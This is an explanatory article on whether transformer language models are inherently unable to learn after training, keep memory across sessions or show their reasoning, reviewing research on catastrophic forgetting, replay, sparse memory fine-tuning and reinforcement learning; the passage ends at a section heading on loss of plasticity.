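# Are the limits of transformer language models built in? Learning from experience, memory across sessions and visible reasoning

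## The three claims and how a transformer works

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Nearly all widely used ones, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the transformer the standard architecture for building large language models.

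Critics of the transformer mostly concede how well it has done, but they argue that some of its faults will remain however large the networks become. They say a transformer cannot learn from experience after training, build up knowledge from one session to the next, or show how it reaches an answer. Other researchers think these are engineering problems that more work will solve. To judge between the two views, it helps to know how the network produces a single word.

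### Producing one token

A transformer's input and output are tokens, fragments of text that average roughly four characters. If the input is "The capital of Peru is", software splits it into tokens and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. It also encodes each token's position in the text in those numbers.

The vectors then go up through a fixed stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention is the part that lets each position draw on the positions before it. At every position the layer computes three new vectors from the current one: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at position t with the key at every position s up to and including t, and converts the comparisons into shares that add up to one:

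share(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_{r ≤ t} exp(q_t · k_r / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The result at position t is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its share. A Manning programming book calls this "a kind of fuzzy dictionary", in which approximate matches return approximate answers. At the position of "is", a well-trained network might give large shares to "capital" and "Peru".

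The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that came in, so the vector at "is" gradually comes to hold the information needed to continue the sentence. After the last layer, the network turns that vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, say "Lima", appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs.

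The weights are the numbers that turn one vector into the next. They make up the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, and the matrices inside the feed-forward networks. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, none of which change while the model produces text.

The software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them in each round. They stay the same because earlier tokens never draw on later ones. The cache grows with each new token, and if the context is L tokens long and the vectors have C numbers each, it holds on the order of L × C numbers in every layer. The work of attention grows faster, because the model compares every token with every earlier one. An input twice as long takes four times the processing, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*.

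The context window is all the text that the model can draw on at one time (its instructions, the conversation so far and its own output). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had room for about two million tokens, or some 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn* in the AI news publication Transformer. When a session ends, the operator normally discards the cache.

Information passes from earlier tokens to later ones by two routes, the cache and the written text. Through the cache, each layer can use what the same layer computed from its inputs at earlier positions, but this information moves only to later positions and higher layers. The top layer's results can return to the bottom of the stack only as a written token. This limits the computation behind any single token, so a calculation that needs more successive steps than the stack can provide has to go through text. A model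 gets past this limit with its chain of thought, the text it writes to itself on the way to an answer.

### Where the weights come from

At the start of training the weights are random. The training software feeds the network a stretch of real text and compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right token. For each weight w, calculus gives the slope of the loss L with respect to that weight, and gradient descent moves the weight a small step downhill:

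w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The constant η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over a vast body of text, a phase they call pretraining.

Fine-tuning continues the same training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as medical questions or polite replies. A variant that needs less computing power, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares the extra weights to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for small changes but can't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

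In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt without a correct text to copy, a person or a program scores it, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Developers first used people's ratings but now increasingly use tasks that a program can check, such as code that must run or a proof that must hold. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding.

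Transformers largely displaced an older design, the recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called its state. At each step, it computes a new state from the old state and the new item. The fixed size keeps memory use low, but the state is also small, and such networks tended to lose the beginning of a long input before they reached the end. However, a recurrent network can carry the result of one step into the next as numbers, without having to output it as text. Several proposed successors to the transformer bring back some form of recurrence.

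### What the critics claim

A little notation is useful because the three claims, if stated too loosely, are either trivially true or plainly false. We can write the network as a function f_θ(x), where θ is all the weights and x is the text in the context window.

*No learning from experience.* After release, the weights θ stay the same, even when a user praises or corrects an answer. Anything the model picks up in use has to be in x. Transformer defines learning as what happens when a model updates its weights, and by that definition a model with fixed weights cannot learn, which leaves nothing to investigate. Yet language models get better at a task when the prompt contains examples of it, as OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020. To have any content, the claim must be the stronger one that experience can teach a person things that no text in a context window can teach a transformer.

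*No accumulation across sessions.* A new session begins with the same weights θ, and its input x contains nothing from the previous session unless somebody adds it, as commercial products do. Claude, for example, appears to remember its users because the system keeps chat information in a separate database and consults it when needed. Critics hold that accumulating such notes is a poor substitute for becoming more competent.

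The claim that transformers don't expose their reasoning often combines two complaints. One is that the computation inside the layers consists of billions of operations on numbers that have no obvious meaning to a human reader. The other is that the chain of thought, which anyone can read, may not reflect what caused the answer. The second problem could remain even if interpretability researchers made great progress on the first.

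### Pathway's three bottlenecks

The clearest statement of all this comes from Pathway, a company with about 27 employees and headquarters in Palo Alto that is developing an architecture called Dragon Hatchling, or BDH. Investors valued it at $500 million in a seed round that brought its total funding to $30 million, as the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita reported in *Więcej inteligencji za mniej. Polacy stworzyli model, która może zmienić wyścig AI*. Pathway describes its business as "replacing the transformer architecture", so it has a commercial interest in its diagnosis, though that doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. Its *Why search for a brain-inspired network?* (2026), published on 7 August, is more careful than the company's marketing and sets out three bottlenecks that the company considers "strongly tied" to the transformer.

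The *token bottleneck* argument is that a transformer can spend billions of operations on one step but must then reduce the result to a single token. Longer thinking therefore takes a lot of computation, because the model keeps recomputing what it could not carry forward. This is a fair description of the route from the top of the stack back to the bottom, but it understates what passes between steps, since the cache also carries forward many numbers that never become words. Pathway also concedes that a transformer with a chain of thought can in theory carry out any computation. The remaining objection is that transformers use too much computation and pass too little information between steps, which is a serious practical problem but does not make any computation impossible in theory.

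Pathway's *memory bottleneck* covers the critics' first two claims. A transformer has a long-term memory in its fixed weights, which are matrices, and a short-term memory in its cache, which is a list with an entry for every token. These forms are quite different, and Pathway sees "no evident pathway for context to consolidate into parameters". The cache also only gets longer. A good memory would let unimportant items fade and compress repeated experiences into something durable, whereas transformer systems rely on workarounds such as summaries and retrieval from a database.

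A developer can, however, fine-tune a transformer on yesterday's conversations. Pathway is right that the network doesn't do this by itself, and that the different forms of the two memories make it awkward. Pathway's own design, BDH, gives both memories the same shape, which the company says makes a transfer "easier to conceive", but it puts the transfer itself outside the scope of both its 2025 paper and its August explainer. In BDH-CQ, the reasoning system that Pathway presented the same month, the learned parameters stay fixed during use, as a transformer's do. The sales material makes stronger claims. *Pathway's BDH*, in which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends the architecture to companies, describes transformers as "stuck in a Groundhog Day loop" and BDH as learning from every interaction.

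The last item on the list, which Pathway calls the *scientific unknown*, is that no formal rule connects a transformer's small-scale operations with the reasoning people observe from outside. Engineers who change a model's size or settings cannot derive in advance how its failures will change, so they have to test. This is true, but it differs from the complaint that users cannot see how a model reached a particular answer. A theory that predicted how stability varies with scale would not make any single answer easier to explain. The scientific unknown is also a gap in present knowledge, and someone could supply the missing theory without changing the network.

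Two items on the list are in tension. The obvious cure for the token bottleneck is latent reasoning, in which the model carries its intermediate results forward as numbers and writes less down, but that leaves less for a person to read. Pathway hopes to recover visibility through individually identifiable units and connections in the network. It is an open question whether an auditor could learn as much from these as from written steps, and a critic who wants fast, wordless reasoning that people can still inspect needs an answer to it.

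### Critics who blame something else

Pathway blames the transformer's architecture, but many other critics blame it only partly or not at all. *Transformer* found the same split among researchers who have left large AI companies to build alternatives. Some think the problem is the structure of language models, while others think it is how people train them.

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026), which grew out of work at Meta, makes the most developed case against the way models are trained. Its claim that deployed AI models "learn essentially nothing" sounds as sweeping as Pathway's, but Dupoux, LeCun and Malik blame a training process that relies on people. Engineers collect and clean the data, choose the objective, run pretraining, fine-tune the model, then measure the results and adjust the recipe. If the world turns out to differ from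 the training data, the model cannot adapt, and the experts have to build a new one. Learning does take place in such a system, but humans do the part that an animal does for itself. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik write that developers have "outsourced" it.

Adding data will not fix this, they argue, because real life keeps producing rare cases and keeps changing. Current systems cannot choose their own training data, switch between ways of learning, or sense how well they are doing. There are three obstacles to building systems that can. First, researchers study learning from observation (System A) and learning from action (System B) in separate subfields. Second, engineers now coordinate learning from outside the model, and nothing inside it does this job. The paper's proposed controller, System M, would take it over. Third, nobody has an effective method for building all three systems together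 at scale.

Their proposal for that last problem borrows from evolution. The inner loop is the life of one agent, which learns from its environment, directed by a fixed controller. The outer loop adjusts the agent's starting design, φ, to improve a score for the whole life. Each complete life yields only one data point for the outer loop, so the method may need millions of simulated lives, each with its own millions of data points. Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learning of broad scope is probably "decades away". They regard recent methods that adapt a model while it is running as minor variations on a rigid system.

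Very little of this argument is specific to transformers. Any network trained offline and then frozen has the same fault, so a new architecture trained that way would have it too. By its own description, the paper offers a diagnosis and a proposed design. It contains no experiment in which a transformer fails and an A-B-M system succeeds. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the argument, since his start-up AMI Labs has raised more than a billion dollars to pursue an alternative to language models.

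Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, makes a narrower criticism. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* reports his complaint that a model which fails at something has no good way to use that failure to revise what it knows. Tworek, who left OpenAI to work on this problem, calls AI training a "fundamentally fragile process", unlike human learning, which stabilizes itself.

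Reinforcement learning does update a model after failure, but it does so during training, on tasks that come with a score, and it works best when some attempts succeed. If every attempt at a hard problem fails and earns the same score, a simple form of the method has no basis for favoring one over another, so the model learns nothing. Tworek's remark, made on a podcast, is testimony from someone with first-hand knowledge of these methods, not a measurement. It suggests a weakness in the learning procedure but gives no particular reason to think that a different architecture would do better.

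Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is another severe critic of language models, but he considers the loss of old knowledge during new training "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called the lack of continual learning a huge problem, but he would not be surprised if fine-tuning a model during use eventually solved it.

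Among the optimists, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning may turn out to be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that further scaling alone will produce something that nobody can tell apart from human learning. Lambert's position is the hardest for the critics to answer because it could hold even if no transformer learned as a person does, as long as the difference stopped mattering. But it is a forecast, and the other two claims rest on evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

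### Design, training or deployment

These people often argue past one another because "transformers cannot do this" can mean three things. A design limit means that no setting of θ in f_θ(x) lets the network do the task. A training limit means that a suitable θ exists, but the training procedure either does not find it or ruins something else on the way. A deployment limit means that the model could already do the task if the people running it ran it differently.

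| Kind of limit | Everyday example | Smallest change that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A text-only model cannot describe a photograph. The picture never enters the network, so no choice of weights would help. | Add a component that turns images into vectors. |
| Training | A model fresh from pretraining may continue a quiz question with another quiz question, because much of the text it trained on looks like that. | Fine-tune the same network on questions with answers. |
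| Deployment | A user corrects a chatbot on Monday and meets the same mistake in a new chat on Tuesday. | Save the correction and put it in Tuesday's context window. |

Design limits, training limits and deployment limits each need different evidence. One model's failure, however large the model, shows only that its particular weights cannot do the task. Establishing a design limit requires an argument that covers all possible weights, usually a proof. A training limit becomes clear when the same network succeeds after different training, and a deployment limit when the same weights succeed under different operating rules.

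Asking for the smallest change also shows that removing one limit can reveal another. Keeping the weights fixed is the operator's choice, and Transformer gives good reasons for it. If a model updated itself on every user's feedback, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably erode its original training. Engram, a start-up featured in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, has made the opposite choice and wants to train each team's knowledge into the weights. So far this looks like a deployment limit. But once the weights can change, new training may overwrite old knowledge. Researchers call this sudden loss catastrophic forgetting, and it is a problem with the learning procedure. If every learning procedure failed in the same way, the design itself would become the suspected cause. The verdict on "It cannot learn from experience" may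 therefore depend on how many obstacles have already been removed.

It is also unclear what counts as a transformer. Google's Titans, from December 2024, runs a small memory module next to a larger core model. The module updates its own weights during use while the core stays frozen. *Transformer* treats this as a step away from transformers, although LoRA also attaches extra weights to a frozen model and hardly anyone considers the result a new architecture. A network that runs the same layers twice before it produces a token is a similar borderline case. BDH is also borderline in a way, since Pathway calls it "post-transformer" but also explains it as a rewriting of attention.

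No experiment can refute the claim that transformers have built-in limits if every modified network counts as something new, or confirm it if every modified network still counts as a transformer. It is more informative to say what somebody had to add or change, whether that was a saved note in the prompt, an extra training run, a memory module beside an otherwise ordinary stack, or the attention in every layer.

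## Training a model on new facts, one batch after another

If a model can't learn because its weights are fixed, the direct remedy is to keep updating them. An operator could gather each day's corrections, documents and news and fine-tune the model on them overnight with existing tools. But this risks catastrophic forgetting, which can begin within a thousand training steps.

### Two facts and two weights

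A network with two weights can show why. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned fact A, that the input (1, 1) should give 2, with the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. Training then continues on fact B alone, that the input (1, 0) should give 3. The network outputs 1, which is 2 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent changes each weight by η × error × that weight's input, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.5, w₁ rises by 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, and w₂ doesn't change because its input is zero.

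| | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (should be 2) | Output on B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After one step | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| After two steps | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| After many steps | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The network learns B perfectly but no longer gets A right, because both facts use w₁ and the loss on B doesn't include the error on A. One step on B changes the output on A by η × (error on B) × (x_A · x_B), where the dot product of the two inputs, x_A · x_B, is 1 here. If the two inputs had no weights in common, the dot product would be 0 and training on B would not change the output on A. In a larger network, the slopes of the output with respect to every weight replace the inputs, but the rule is the same for small steps.

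This little network could have held both facts with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which give 2 on A and 3 on B. Training on B alone never reaches those weights because it doesn't change w₂. A language model has billions of weights, so it has far more room for solutions that fit both old and new facts. But in an ordinary feed-forward layer, every weight takes part in processing every token, so no weights are used only for a new fact.

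### A problem older than the transformer

McCloskey and Cohen described the effect in 1989, 28 years before the transformer, in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. Their small network learned addition facts involving the number one, then lost them while it learned those involving two. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the blog Infinite Faculty, explains that this troubled psychologists because children learn one thing after another, so a network that needs all its training examples shuffled together is a poor model of how a child learns. Engineers mostly avoided the problem by shuffling the examples.

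Transformers also lose accuracy on earlier tasks when they are trained on new ones. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, trained two older language models on three versions of a symbolic puzzle, one version at a time. BERT has a separate set of weights for each layer, while ALBERT applies the same layer weights repeatedly. ALBERT learned the later versions faster, but after training on a new version, both models' accuracy on the earlier ones fell to nearly zero.

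### Replay and penalties

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new. If training alternates between A and B in the two-weight network, each pass over A reverses some of the damage done by B, and the weights gradually move to the joint solution (3, −1). Replay requires keeping the old data, however, and *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, lists storage and privacy as its main drawbacks. The amount of material to replay also grows as the model learns more.

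Regularisation needs no old data. It adds a penalty to the loss for moving weights away from their earlier values, usually with a larger penalty on weights that mattered more for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, is the best-known version. If we add half the squared change in each weight to the loss on B, w₁ stops at 2. The network then outputs 3 on A, where it should output 2, and 2 on B, where it should output 3, even though other weights would give the right output on both.

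Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) are more critical of penalties in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. They analyze the training dynamics of a simplified one-layer transformer that stores facts as associations between tokens. Without any countermeasure, the new data alone determine where the model's weights end up, so the old facts disappear completely. A penalty could preserve a fact only if every weight that stores it counted as important, which does not happen in a model full of facts. In their analysis, a penalty therefore only slows the forgetting, whereas replay changes where the weights end up. Experiments on invented biographies with ordinary multi-layer models showed the same pattern.

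Wang and colleagues also let the model write its own replay text, which helps when the original training data are secret. They prompt the old model with the parts of each new document that attract the most attention. In one test, they trained a small model, Pythia-160M, on a mix that was half replay. It got the first token of old answers right 56% of the time, which is still only a little over half but well above the 21% with an earlier way of generating replay. Both versions learned the new facts about equally well.

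Penalizing changes in the model's outputs seems to work better than penalizing changes in its individual weights. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested this in LoRA fine-tuning of models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, using a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Combined with replay of text that resembles the original training data, a light penalty reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new material as well as under standard fine-tuning. A penalty ten times as heavy removed nearly all the forgetting, but the models learned the new material slightly less well. These results come from fine-tuning on one body of data, though, not from a model that keeps learning for months.

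Replay does not always help. Redman and colleagues gave ALBERT and BERT a puzzle that required combining what they had learned in separate stages, and both failed. Training that gradually blended the stages fixed the failure in ALBERT but not in BERT, which had settled into a shortcut during its first stage. The two networks differ mainly in whether their layers share weights, so the result gives some support to the view that the design is at fault. However, the models were trained from scratch on a toy problem, and ALBERT is also a transformer.

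### Updating a few memory slots

The two-weight example suggests another solution, which is to store new and old facts in different weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried this at Meta on a model with 1.3 billion weights and 22 layers. In layer 12 they replaced the feed-forward network with a memory layer, a table of one million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but these are trained weights and are not computed from the current text. For every token, the layer compares a query with the keys, picks the 32 best matches for each of four heads, and adds up their values. Each token therefore uses a tiny share of the table.

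That is still not selective enough. Some slots serve grammar or other general purposes and come up in almost any text, so rewriting them damages everything. Lin and colleagues borrowed a formula from document search, TF-IDF, which ranks a word highly if it is frequent in one document and rare elsewhere. For slot i, the score is

score(i) = c(i) / Σ_j c(j) × log[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) counts how often the current batch used the slot, |B| is the number of background batches drawn from general web text (1,000 in the main experiments), and n(i) is the number of those batches in which the slot appeared. A slot that accounts for 1% of the lookups in the current batch but appears in every background batch scores zero, because log(1001/1001) = 0, and stays frozen. A slot with only 0.1% of the lookups that appears in just nine background batches scores 0.001 × log(1001/10), or about 0.0046,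 so it ranks far higher. Training then changes only the values of the top t slots. For single facts, t = 500 was enough.

The main test used 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The model saw one fact at a time, in a batch of 64 paraphrases of the same statement. Lin and colleagues then measured how well it still answered unrelated questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. The score dropped by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory updates. With sparse updates, the model also learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. In a second experiment, the models read 1,824 passages from Wikipedia articles, one after another. They learned about equally well with all three methods, and the sparse updates again caused much less forgetting.

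These percentages describe falls from a low starting score. The ordinary model scored only 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions when trained with learning rates too small to teach it anything. The methods also used different optimisers. The sparse method used plain gradient descent, while full fine-tuning and LoRA used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. The sparse method still forgot less when every method used AdamW, so the optimiser does not explain the gap. With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning reached 0.65 on the new facts only when its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.01, while sparse updates reached more than 0.7 on the new facts.

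The memory layer reduced forgetting only in combination with a careful rule for updating it. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that a batch touched, forgetting returned, and when they fine-tuned the whole memory model, it was severe. The tests also covered only factual recall, which a system can handle by looking facts up in a database, as Lin and colleagues concede. They want models that get better at coding from experience, but they have not shown that a few hundred memory slots could hold such a skill.

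*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) provides partial outside support. The group, at the University of Michigan, added memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which had been trained without them. Removing three feed-forward networks damaged the model, so the group first had to retrain it on general instructions. Sparse updates then taught it new facts quickly and with little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning hurt its arithmetic. A new rule for choosing memory slots did better than TF-IDF on one set of questions and worse on another.

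This supports the general idea but doesn't confirm the figures of 89, 71 and 11. Goyal and colleagues report their results only as graphs, and they describe the set-up inconsistently, giving 20,000 examples for the recovery phase in one place and 10,000 in another. Full fine-tuning was also a weak baseline in their runs, because it learned little of the new material and still forgot the old.

### Learning from the model's own answers

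The training method affects how much a model forgets, even when the network's design stays the same. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy given answers. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B with different settings on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each method, they looked at the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the model improved on the new task and kept its old abilities nearly intact. With supervised fine-tuning, it reached similar scores on the new task but lost old abilities, and in mathematics even small gains came with large losses.

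Their explanation starts from the fact that most tasks have many good solutions. Suppose the original model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, gives a correct answer in wording P 30% of the time, and gives one in wording Q 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning draws samples from the model and rewards P and Q alike. In the ideal case it removes the wrong answer and scales up the others in proportion, to 75% P and 25% Q. An annotator who happens to write everything in wording Q would instead push the model to 100% Q. Both models now always answer correctly, but the second has moved further. We can measure the move with the KL divergence between the new probabilities π and the original ones π₀:

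KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

This gives about 0.92 for the model trained on its own samples and 2.30 for the one trained on the annotator's. The paper's name refers to this preference for the nearest solution. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution with the smallest divergence from the starting point. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, and that the possible models form a convex set, which real networks generally don't.

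Shenfeld and colleagues also propose a law that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much the model forgets of everything else. To test it, they trained a small three-layer network, without attention, to label handwritten digits as even or odd after it had also learned to recognise clothing. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models. They also calculated which correct labels for the digits would shift the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so forgetting depends on the source of the training answers rather than on reinforcement learning itself. The law uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π₀‖π), from the one in the proof, though the two predicted forgetting almost equally well in the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues say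 they do not know why a large shift on one task should disturb others, or whether the law holds for the largest models.

Independent work supports the basic finding. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues at Princeton compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They used different target tasks and counted the loss of safety behaviour as forgetting. Reinforcement learning again forgot less and learned as much or more in most cases. They too attributed this to the model's use of its own current output. Supervised training on the original model's answers was not enough to prevent forgetting, but the model forgot much less if it generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. The KL penalty that developers often add to reinforcement learning did not explain the result, because the trade-off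 between learning and forgetting was similar without it, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), Lai and colleagues also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning on a sequence of tasks involving images and text.

Reinforcement learning is of limited use for learning new facts from experience, because it gains little from a task on which every attempt fails. It can hardly teach a model the name of a chief executive appointed last week, for example. It protects old knowledge by staying close to what the model could already do. For new facts, somebody has to supply the text and train the model on it with supervised learning, which has the same side effects as before.

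### TFGN and the claim of no forgetting

The most ambitious claim in this area comes from *TFGN*, a single-author paper published in May (Ganguli, 2026). It describes an addition to the transformer that supposedly lets it train on one domain after another without replay, penalties or any signal that the domain has changed. The models trained on a billion tokens each of English prose, Python code, mathematics, biomedical text, Chinese and JavaScript, in that order. They ranged from about 398 million to 9 billion weights, but the largest trained on only the first three domains.

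Ganguli measures forgetting by perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Backward transfer is the relative change in perplexity on earlier domains after training on later ones, with negative values meaning that perplexity rose. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with TFGN added scored −0.007, a rise of about 0.7%. A smaller model trained through all six domains scored −0.083 with TFGN and −1.170 with ordinary fine-tuning, which more than doubled its perplexity. Forgetting on that scale is easy to see in a model's output. After its Python phase, an ordinary network of the Llama design continued the opening "The history of artificial intelligence began in" with program code.

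The comparisons are weaker than they look. The TFGN model that scored −0.007 started from Llama's trained weights, whereas the ordinary 8-billion-weight network started from random ones, an imbalance that Ganguli acknowledges. When both started from random weights, TFGN scored −0.095 and the ordinary network −0.374, but the ordinary network had been trained on only half as many tokens per domain. In the six-domain test, TFGN had 739 million weights and ordinary fine-tuning had 355 million, so some of the benefit may come from the extra weights. TFGN also seems to learn less, and a network that changes less will forget less. Its largest drop in perplexity on a newly learned domain was 67%, compared with 85% for ordinary fine-tuning.

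Ganguli attributes the result to updates from different domains being almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of at most about 0.09. In the two-weight example, this corresponds to a dot product close to zero. This is the right goal, but directions in a space with hundreds of millions of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, so the number means little without the same measurement on an ordinary network. A more basic problem is that Ganguli keeps the mechanism secret and offers access under a non-disclosure agreement, so nobody can rebuild TFGN from the paper. Until an outside group tests it, the claim deserves much less weight than Lin's or Shenfeld's, whose methods are public.

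### Two arguments for a hard limit

All of this evidence is experimental, and someone could still find a better method. Critics would need a proof to show that forgetting is a permanent fault, and they could cite two results.

The more famous one is in the title of a 2020 paper by Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, *Optimal Continual Learning Has Perfect Memory and Is NP-Hard*. The paper treats a learner as an abstract procedure that meets tasks one at a time, may store information between them, and must always end up with weights acceptable for every task so far. In the two-weight network, the acceptable weights for fact A form the line w₁ + w₂ = 2, and those for fact B form the line w₁ = 3, which crosses the first at (3, −1). A learner that has stored only its current weights, (1, 1), cannot determine which changes would preserve fact A, but one that has stored the whole line for A can move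 along it to the crossing. Since the next task might require any point on that line, a learner that must never fail has to store the equivalent of a full description of what every earlier task allows, which is what "perfect memory" means in the title.

"NP-hard" describes how difficult it is to find the crossing. Two lines make this easy, but the acceptable sets for real tasks have complicated shapes, and no known procedure can find a common point in every case without taking impractically long as the problem grows.

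The proof assumes that the learner must be optimal on any sequence of tasks within a very broad class. It does not cover a learner that is allowed to get slightly worse, or one whose tasks resemble each other, as real ones do. Worst-case hardness is also a poor guide to ordinary practice. Finding the best weights for a small network on a single task is NP-hard too, yet developers can train enormous networks because good weights are enough. The proof does not depend on attention, layers or tokens, so any limit it placed on the transformer would apply to every successor as well. It is more useful as a reason why replay should work better than penalties, since stored examples roughly describe what an old task allows.

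Hahn and Raghavan (2026), in *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning*, draw on a theorem about capacity, by which they mean a network's ability to represent its tasks. Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025) give the full proof. The theorem assumes a fixed number of updates per task, a small learning rate, a loss function with no infinitely steep parts, and some real change with every new task. Under these conditions, capacity diverges as tasks accumulate, and the network represents them less and less well. Hahn and Raghavan conclude that updating only the weights "is bound to fail" and that the network itself must change as it learns. Their method adds neurons and transfers the old knowledge to the larger network, and they report improvements of up to a hundredfold over fixed-size networks.

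This theorem comes closer to a design limit, because it concerns what a fixed architecture can do. But it also allows only a small, constant number of small training steps, which would restrict any learner, and it assumes that the tasks never stop changing. A finite network cannot store an unlimited amount of unrelated material, and neither can a brain, so the practical question is how soon this becomes a problem. The theorem as Hahn and Raghavan state it gives no estimate for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

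They say their framework covers feed-forward, recurrent, convolutional and graph networks "and even a large language model", so it is weaker evidence against the transformer in particular. Their experiments use feed-forward, convolutional and graph networks. Engineers can also apply the recommended remedy to transformers, by adding slots to a memory layer or widening a feed-forward network.

### Whether the old knowledge is really gone

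All the scores so far measure what a model outputs, but a model can still contain information that it fails to output. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reviews several studies that examined networks after they seemed to have forgotten a task. The early layers often still held the information needed for the task, and a simple linear readout could extract much of it. Most of the damage was near the output, and researchers recovered the earlier tasks fairly easily by retraining only the output layers.

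A rough analogy is an office in which someone has relabelled the filing cabinets. The files are all there, but a clerk who follows the new labels brings back the wrong one. If that is what happens in a language model, the network that answered a sentence about history with Python code may have kept much of its knowledge of history. Retraining the output layers to repair this takes examples of the old task, so it is a small amount of replay, and it doesn't help a user who gets the wrong answer today. The repair is still strong evidence against the idea that new training must erase old knowledge, though the essay's own claim is only that the problem "may not be fundamental".

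The essay also argues that commercial language models already go through several rounds of training and still work. Developers train them on web text, then on selected documents, then on example conversations, and then with reinforcement learning. If each stage erased what the model learned in the one before, the products would not work. Larger networks and pretrained networks also forget less, which is a reason to be cautious about results from models with half a billion or a billion weights, including those of Lin and colleagues and of Goyal and colleagues. But a development team plans those stages, mixes the data and checks the result before release, and nobody does this for a model that updates itself every night on whatever its users typed.

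Forgetting therefore looks mainly like a training limit. Replay, a penalty on outputs and training on the model's own answers all reduce it sharply in an ordinary transformer, and the two-weight example shows how training can miss a solution that the network has the capacity to hold. Lin's memory layer also changes the design, but only in one of 22 layers. Finite size is a limit of the design, but the transformer shares it with every other network that does not grow.

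Critics can still point out that these experiments are short. Lin and colleagues taught their model 1,000 facts, and Ganguli's longest run had six stages. An assistant that learned from its work would take in more than that in a few weeks and would have to keep learning for years. It would need to retain what it already knew and also remain able to learn, because long training can reduce a network's ability to learn anything new.

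## Why networks lose the ability to learn, and continual backpropagation

Loss of plasticity is the gradual decline in a network's ability to learn new things as training continues. It is a separate problem from catastrophic forgetting, because a network can become bad at learning new tasks whether or not it remembers the old ones. Most engineers never notice it, since they train a network once and then stop. The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, Nature, 2024), from Richard Sutton's group at the University of Alberta.

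### Two thousand pairs of pictures

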